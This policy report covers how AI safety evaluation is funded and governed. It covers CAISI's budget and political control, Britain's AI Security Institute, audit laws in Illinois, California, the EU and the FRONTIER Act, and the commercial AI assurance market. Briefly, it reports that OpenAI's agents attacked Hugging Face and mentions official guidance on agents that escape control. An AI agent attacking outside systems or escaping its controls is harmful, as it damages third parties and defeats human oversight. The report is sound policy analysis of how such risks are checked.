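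The posts could be hard to fill. The highest salary on NIST's list is $169,279, while METR was offering researchers at least $250,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to join the centre for limited "tours of duty". They would bring recent knowledge of how companies train models, but moving between evaluators and developers creates a conflict of interest.

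NIST's target is for CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 if it gets the increase, or four and then five if it doesn't. The extra $16 million works out at $4 million for each additional report in the first year, although it would also pay for tests that the centre keeps private. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Unless that changes, the centre cannot meet either target.

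### Where the 2027 money stands

Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for NIST by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May that would keep the programme for small manufacturers but cut NIST's laboratories almost exactly as the president asked, leaving them $119 million below their 2026 level, according to the committee's Democrats. Senate Republican leaders did not release their text until 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

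| NIST's total budget | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $325 million below the 2025 level | $854 million |
| House | $1.28 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Senate committee | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Final law | $1.847 billion, in January 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

These totals do not show what either chamber would give CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists artificial intelligence among the fields that NIST's $1.1 billion should support, but gives no figure for the centre. A committee could reject most of the president's cuts and still refuse the increase he proposed for CAISI.

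In the meantime, a continuing resolution funded the government. President Trump signed it on 2 September, and it ran until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that it largely kept spending at 2026 levels. By late November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who expected another continuing resolution to last until February or March.

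The White House was also preparing for a long wait. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes its request for a further extension to 31 March, with exceptions for programmes that could not operate on the old budget. The exceptions Akin names are mostly military, along with $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, and do not include CAISI. If Congress agreed to those terms, the centre would have about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, compared with about $14 million under the president's plan. It would then have six months to use whatever increase Congress finally approved.

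The delay also leaves part of the decision to a new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. They may want different cuts and increases from the outgoing Republicans, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. CAISI has supporters in both parties, so the change probably threatens the timing of its money more than the increase itself.

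Congress is considering a separate bill that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the president had requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, told Kratsios at the July hearing that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to House rules, which kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount. After three years at $10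 million, the centre had support from both parties for more money, but no law had provided it.

### More duties for the same money

The centre's work has expanded while its budget has not. In 2025 and 2026 Congress and the administration expected it to do all of the following:

- Evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. Congress included this in the 2026 funding deal, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. CAISI had already compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones in 2025.
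- Test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and track AI progress around the world.
- Manage voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers and give them feedback on their models.
- Coordinate other federal agencies' work on AI risks, though Transformer describes this duty as theoretical.
- Develop technical standards. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Kratsios wanted this to be the centre's focus.
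- Advise companies on what to do when an agent escapes control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that the centre and two security agencies published in October 2026, which tells developers to limit agents' access, prepare ways to stop them quickly and use independent outside auditors.

Kratsios's wish to focus on standards does not fit easily with the rest of this list. A standard can take years to write and should remain useful for years afterwards, while a test of a new model has to finish within days or weeks and be repeated for the next model. An organisation with $10 million cannot do much of both, and the choice between them changes with the priorities of each administration.

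Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, and almost six times the money, counting CAISI's loan. At about $1.33 to the pound, the institute's £66 million was worth $88 million, nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress provided. The British institute therefore has considerably more to spend per person, which matters because each employee may need a lot of computing. The £120 million from the Budget will widen the gap unless Congress increases CAISI's funding.

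### The centre's part in model releases

In 2026 the American government intervened in the release of frontier models, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying, then approving, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A government might want its own evaluators for such decisions, but Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor part in them.

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Chris Fall, who then led the centre, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. Transformer found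 little sign that the centre's tests affected the decision.

Developers' system cards support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Those for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 describe several vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI may give some results to companies and officials in secret. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI evaluation, so it is part of a community that generally wants stronger public testing. Still, its account of the Mythos decision names the people involved and is consistent with CAISI's lack of legal power.

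More money would only partly solve this. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million a year the centre could do slightly more of its present work, and do it slightly better. No federal agency or company would have to act on the results. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and has senior staff with connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Officials may take the institute's warnings seriously because they know the people who give them.

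### Stable money and political control

CAISI's budget stayed the same for three years while its name and leadership changed. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" to emphasise innovation and standards. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

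The administration also chose the centre's leaders and controlled what it could publish. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of Associated Press reporting. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page on the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White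 House office.

The White House did all this without cutting the centre's budget. Congress had tried to limit changes to federal agencies through the 2026 funding deal, which bars them from eliminating programmes, moving offices or cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or money without congressional approval. Rules like these can stop an administration from closing the centre, but not from dismissing its director or keeping a report secret, so an evaluator with secure funding can still lack independence.

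Obernolte's bill would help with some of this. He argues that it is unhealthy for every new administration to set up its own agency, and that the centre needs a long-term mission. A law that listed the centre's duties would make them harder to abandon, and might persuade more specialists to take jobs there. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning the public about a successful American product. Some lawmakers have therefore considered moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Each has useful knowledge, but a centre inside the Defense Department might publish even less.

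British ministers can change the institute's purpose as easily as the White House can change CAISI's, and they did so when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. They can also change its budget more easily than an American president can, because DSIT may move money between programmes and a chancellor who leads a governing majority seldom loses a vote on a Budget. This helped the institute in 2026. Within about three months of OpenAI admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the British government announced £120 million. In July, Obernolte cited the same attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, but almost five months later Congress had added no money.

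The same freedom would let a future chancellor cut the institute's budget quickly. In the United States, the need for agreement delayed an increase for CAISI, but it also helped NIST in 2026, when Congress refused the deep cuts the president wanted. So far the British arrangement has produced the better-funded evaluator. Its funding depends on ministers continuing to see AI testing as useful, and the American centre's recent history shows how fast such support can change under a new government.

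Although publicly funded, both institutes also depend on the companies for access, because neither can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Governments have more influence than METR or Apollo, because they can restrict exports, buy a company's products or threaten new laws. But ministers and presidents hold those powers, so an institute has to persuade them to act. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would give CAISI the power to license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to retain a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations.

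## Laws that require audits and who pays under them

A law can make companies pay for audits without using public money. It specifies which companies must buy an audit, how often they need one, who may carry it out, and the penalty for not having one. Each of these affects how much companies spend. Two audits a year cost roughly twice as much as one, and a company may skip the audit if the fine is smaller than the auditor's fee.

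When the law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared American AI laws in July 2026, only Illinois required a third-party audit. Virginia had told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that a government licenses or recognises. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, and a bill in Congress would require more auditing than Illinois does.

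### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. A company qualifies if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

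The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's safety planning rules. These require it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also require it to publish a report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about these risks.

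The audit is therefore a check on compliance, and the auditor does not have to run any tests on a model. If a company commits in its framework to having outsiders test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, the auditor should find out whether they did. The auditor has little to check if the company commits to little. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which could bring evaluators more work, but the Act sets no minimum for how much third-party assessment a company must use.

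Its rules on payment and independence are short:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.
- The auditor must be competent, and must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor's report must name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

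The developer chooses the auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while also helping businesses adopt Anthropic's tools. The rule on experience allows an accounting firm to take the job and hire specialists for the technical parts.

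Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can restrict them to reading it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act.

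A company that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so skipping a first audit might save a company as much as the fine would cost it. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was more than $3 million an hour. Embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine does, since customers and investors would notice a missing report.

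From 2027, each developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's cost of administering the Act. This fee pays for officials who handle the paperwork and review incident reports. It does not pay for audits, so auditors still depend on fees from the companies they audit.

My Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, reported that lawmakers amended the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the emergency agency. The changes clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire, but it also means nobody has to buy an audit under the Act until more than a year after the Hugging Face break-in.

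### How much auditing Illinois will pay for

Few companies meet both tests. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers, repeats Roll Call's list of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta easily passes the revenue test and has probably trained a large enough model. Microsoft and Amazon also have enough revenue, so whether they are covered depends on how much computing they have used for a single model. Some Chinese developers may be covered too, although Illinois could find it hard to enforce the audit requirement against them.

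Nobody has yet sold an audit under the Act, so its price is unknown. The work resembles the moderate level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, because the auditor reads internal documents and examines how the company makes decisions. The estimates below use Brundage and colleagues' prices and are only illustrative.

| Case | Developers covered | Assumed price per audit | Yearly demand |
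|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| Middle | 6 | $1 million | $6 million |
| High | 10 | $3 million | $30 million |

In the low case, companies buy the cheapest audit they can defend. In the high case, auditors look much deeper than the Act requires and more developers come under it. The middle case seems the most likely for 2028, though the price is less certain than the number of companies.

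Six million dollars a year is only 3% of the roughly $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in embedded evaluation. But Anthropic can change its plans, while the legal duty to be audited continues through a bad year or a change of management. The duty would end only if a company's revenue fell below the threshold, lawmakers repealed the duty, or Congress overrode it.

### California's laws for auditors

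California regulates the sellers of AI audits but doesn't require companies to buy them. The first of its two laws on the subject, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from a company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result.

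The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, for example over a misleading application or a conflict of interest. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence.

SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Earlier versions gave companies a stronger reason to take part. In one, certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a model. A later version offered only a presumption, which a court could reject, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

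That change probably reduced what companies would pay. If a developer faced a $100 million claim and certification cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, certification would be worth $10 million to it, many times the price of an audit. Evidence that a court may or may not find persuasive is worth less. But under the stronger protection, a company could have gone to a lenient certifier to buy protection from claims by people its model had harmed.

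The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. Such audits could include those of hiring or lending software, so most registered auditors may never examine a frontier model.

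AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois does. Auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with the client during an audit. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not join the audit team. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers removed that rule. Licensed accountants can meet the independence requirement by following their profession's standards.

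Registered auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including gaps in the evidence or access they received. Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, but this requirement applies to every covered audit and doesn't depend on the client's consent.

Auditors pay to be on the register before it brings them any income. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a specialist firm with a few employees might not be able to. The final cost could be lower, and the state could pay part of it from general revenue.

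Neither law requires anyone to buy an audit from an IVO, but both could make such purchases more likely. A government department, an insurer or a large customer could insist on an audit from an IVO because the state has already checked its qualifications. Developers that must be audited under Illinois law could also choose an IVO, which would give IVOs some of their first regular work.

### The FRONTIER Act

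Representatives Obernolte and Trahan first proposed federal audits in a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, the safety part became a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which moves the power to license auditors from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

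The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need a yearly compliance audit under nearly the same payment rules as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI, would need both the yearly audit and a licensed IVO, which would assess it continuously and report at least every six months. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, said the bill focused on the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models.

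An IVO would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor, who can report that a company followed its plan even if the plan is weak. The IVO would have to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. That requires knowledge of the models themselves, and probably some testing.

The IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. If the developer rejected the recommendations, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

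The penalties are much higher than in Illinois. A developer that went without a required audit or IVO could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, so complying would be cheaper even for the largest companies.

Developers would choose their own IVOs and presumably pay them. The bill has no payment rule for IVOs like the one for compliance auditors, but it requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs report their funding and revenue sources. If five developers counted as very large, and each bought one compliance audit and two IVO reports a year at $1 million apiece, they would spend a total of $15 million a year. Continuous assessment could easily cost more than that.

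This demand depends on a bill that has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December. The bill does not appear to have moved since. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

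The next Congress may approach the subject differently, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it was still unclear what the new Democratic majorities would do on AI. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

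A federal law could replace the Illinois audit requirement or end it. SB 315 lets a company comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits, so the company would not have to pay for the same work twice. But the wider federal package would limit state laws on how companies build AI, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would bring the Illinois, California and New York safety laws under federal control. The June draft's audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress passed similar terms and then let them lapse, auditors could lose the federal work after Illinois had stopped requiring its own audits.

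### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act itself does not require outside evaluators. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline must show compliance by other means.

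Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. It also does not need them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

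The second exception could weaken demand when evaluators are scarce. The code sets no minimum fee, so a company could offer too little money or time, attract no evaluators, and continue with its own tests. The AI Office would have to notice that the offer was unreasonable.

The AI Office also buys technical help for itself. Its 2025 call for tenders on AI safety offered about €9 million across six lots, far less than Britain's AI Security Institute receives in one year. The lots covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is also the subject of METR's contract with the Office. Under these contracts, a public body chooses and pays the evaluator, so the evaluator does not need to please a developer to get more work.

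| Law or code | Who must buy | How often | Who may do the work | Maximum penalty for going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly from 2028 | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | No requirement | IVOs that the state designates | None |
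| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No requirement | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Yearly | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Yearly audit, plus an IVO report at least every six months | Licensed IVO for the reports | $1 million a day |
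| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | For each such model, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluator | No set fine in the code; the AI Act has its own fines |

### The case for licensed private verifiers

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the source of the California law. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Fathom (2026) argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. It therefore wants the government to set the goal, which in the FRONTIER Act is adequate protection against catastrophe, and let competing verifiers improve the methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

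Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, similarly likes that the bill avoids putting detailed technical standards into law. This is an advantage because tests go out of date quickly and Congress can't revise a statute every few months. A private verifier can also pay its staff more than CAISI can.

Competition among independent verification organisations (IVOs) may reward leniency as well as skill. Suppose the government licenses three IVOs and one tells a developer that its safeguards are inadequate. The developer can hire another the following year. The other two will learn that an unfavourable report can lose them a client, even if nobody asks them for a favourable one. Licensing does not remove this incentive as long as developers choose their own IVO.

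The FRONTIER Act would hold IVOs to account mainly through the threat of losing their licences. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a good reason to put warnings in writing. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect them but make the important warnings harder to find.

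The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO from leniency more effectively if it has several clients. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay $2 million a year, and a strict report would certainly lose it one of them. A lenient report would protect that $2 million but put all $10 million at risk. Judged by one year's income, the IVO would gain from leniency only if the chance of losing its licence were below 20%. An IVO with a single client would lose all its income from either a strict report or revocation, so it would gain from leniency whenever revocation was less than certain.

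The chance of revocation depends on whether the government can recognise poor work before a disaster. The bill lets the under secretary order a second assessment to check an IVO's findings, and it provides for panels of experts to advise on licences. Both measures need officials who understand the models well enough to know when to doubt an IVO's work. Private verification would therefore still depend on a capable, well-funded public evaluator.

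Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to work carefully. The bill protects licensed IVOs from liability for catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would accept the work without some protection, since an IVO that earned $10 million a year could not pay for a billion dollars of damage. But the exemption also covers ordinary carelessness. A narrower version could have made IVOs liable up to a fixed amount, such as several years of fees, so that careless work would cost them money.

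Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Companies would then have more reason to choose a lenient IVO, because a strict report would have more serious consequences. Stronger enforcement would therefore need stronger independence rules.

Illinois has fewer defences against this kind of shopping. It bans financial interests and pay that depends on an audit's results, and it requires companies to publish their audit reports, so outsiders can compare auditors' work. California can suspend an IVO or remove an auditor from its register. But audits in California are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can also stop buying audits altogether. This gives auditors even more reason to please developers than they have when audits are compulsory.

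### Whether there are enough auditors

Under these laws, several companies will turn to the same small group of specialists at about the same time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the group had only a few hundred people in January 2026. At METR's assumed $150 an hour, a $1 million audit would pay for at most about 3.3 years of one person's time. The six Illinois audits in the middle case would need up to 20 full-time people.

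That number is manageable. The FRONTIER Act's extra work could raise it to 50 or more, a sixth of a workforce of 300. The actual shortage could be worse, because independence rules shrink the pool further and developers may want the same few well-known evaluators.

Lawmakers have dealt with the shortage of auditors in different ways. The Illinois General Assembly let auditors contract with experts instead of employing them, but made no exception for a company that cannot find a qualified auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work, and companies would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. The Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent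 they are.

A fixed start date for mandatory audits pushes companies to pay for training and recruitment, but it may also lead them to accept auditors who know little about frontier models. Waiting for qualified auditors avoids this problem at first, but few people may train for the work until they know that someone has to pay for it.

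## The commercial assurance market and estimates of its size

Many buyers of AI assurance don't build AI models. A bank may want to know whether its lending software treats applicants fairly, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients. Spending by these buyers supports a commercial industry much larger than the outside safety testing of frontier models. That industry could supply some of the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. Forecasts of the industry's size in 2030 range from about $1 billion to $276 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

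### Who sells assurance, and to whom

Benchmark firms measure how well models do particular jobs. *Investing in Vals*, an article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs the company, describes how Vals AI tests whether a model can carry out legal research rather than pass a bar exam. Experts help write the tasks, some of which Vals keeps private. Sacra's company profile, *Vals AI*, explains that Vals's public rankings help it sell private tests. Customers for those tests then supply data and advice that improve the next public benchmark.

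Gray Swan, which grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI systems for security weaknesses by attacking them. Its customers include frontier developers and ordinary businesses. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, 11 recent frontier system cards name it as a security evaluator.

Other firms sell governance software, which helps an organisation keep track of the AI systems it uses and the rules that apply to them. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government's study of the market, cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that about 38% of the governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used measurements that could lead to harm.

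Consultancies and accounting firms sell advice, training and audits. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls the market a considerable opportunity for ICAEW's members. Certifiers check an organisation or a product against a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company could meet a standard like this without anyone testing its models for dangerous abilities. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is working on a scheme to check the certifiers.

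Demand is strongest in industries that already pay for similar checks. The specialist firms in the British study sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Public bodies buy assurance too. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that British police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. One British intelligence organisation does most of its assurance itself and buys outside tools only for certain specialist tests.

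Buyers with more technical skill tend to need less outside help, and frontier developers are highly skilled. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, by Armilla AI, a company that sells AI assessments and insurance, lists developers' in-house testing teams among the barriers to the market. It argues that an outsider's check still carries a different kind of credibility with customers and regulators. But a developer that wants only to find its own faults may see little reason to pay for that credibility.

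### How small the frontier part is

No published forecast seems to separate frontier safety work from the rest of the market, but staff numbers give a rough idea of how the two compare. DSIT estimates that 12,572 people worked in AI assurance in Britain. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred frontier safety assessors. If there are 300, they would equal about 2% of the British assurance workforce, though many of them work in other countries.

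British businesses also know much less about the methods that frontier evaluators use. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. An auditor of hiring software may have experience of statistics, law and record-keeping that would help with the compliance audit in Illinois, but would need a specialist's help to judge whether a model could assist someone with a biological weapon.

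Anthropic's agreement with Accenture could make the frontier part of the market much bigger relative to the rest if the companies carry out their plans. Together they expect to invest at least $400 million a year. By comparison, the 84 specialist assurance firms in the British study added about £360 million (about $479 million) of value to the economy, though planned investment and value added are different measures.

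### The British government's market study

DSIT hired the consulting firm Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the British market. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, records a payment of £159,725 to the firm for work on AI assurance between November 2023 and March 2024, probably for this study. The results appeared in November 2024.

Frontier Economics counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in Britain:

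| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | 35% |
| Specialist assurance firms | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

AI developers are the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggests this may be because they can see how their own models work, while outsiders struggle to get access to them. Members of the public in the study's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. The count leaves out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services, so a British equivalent of METR would not be counted.

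The 524 firms generated an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others. A consultancy that bills £1 million and spends £300,000 on software and subcontractors adds £700,000. ICAEW mistakenly describes the £1.01 billion as revenue, but the firms' revenue must have been higher.

Specialists supplied £360 million of the total. Most of the other £650 million probably came from AI developers, because specialists and developers together employed 96% of the assurance workforce. Diversified firms and in-house adopters employed the rest, about 500 people.

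### How the firms were counted

DSIT put the details of the economic analysis in a separate annex by Frontier Economics, and its main report gives the number of firms but doesn't explain how the consultants found them. Counting AI firms is difficult because official statistics have no industry code for them. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes how an earlier study identified them. Researchers agreed on a list of categories, then used language models to search company websites, news, social media, and academic and official sources for firms that fitted. They added information from Companies House, the official register of companies.

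A search like this depends heavily on how companies describe themselves. It may count a firm that has added "responsible AI" to its website but sells nothing new, and miss a testing laboratory that uses older language. DSIT treats the rise from 17 specialist assurance firms in the earlier study to 84 as a sign of significant growth, but some of that rise could come from a wider search or a different definition.

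The definition may have been broad. Another official study, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, estimates that 86,139 people in Britain had AI-related jobs that year. If all the assurance workers were among them, they would make up about 15% of the total, which seems high for an industry the government calls nascent. The two studies define AI work differently, though, so some assurance workers may not be counted in the 86,139.

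### From £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion

The 2024 study projected that the British market could reach £6.53 billion of value added by 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that this figure assumes growth continues at about the same rate as in the previous five years, even if many current obstacles remain. If the market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, it would have to grow by about 18.5% a year to reach that figure.

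DSIT treats the result almost as a minimum, saying the market could exceed £6.53 billion if government and industry act. But small industries often grow quickly at first and then slow down. If growth averaged 10% a year instead, the market would reach only £2.9 billion by 2035.

The study also estimated that possible demand exceeded current sales by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. Such a wide range suggests that little was known about how much customers would buy. Frontier Economics gives several reasons why they might buy too little, including the difficulty of judging an assurance provider's quality, uncertainty about the future of AI, and the fact that some benefits go to people other than the buyer.

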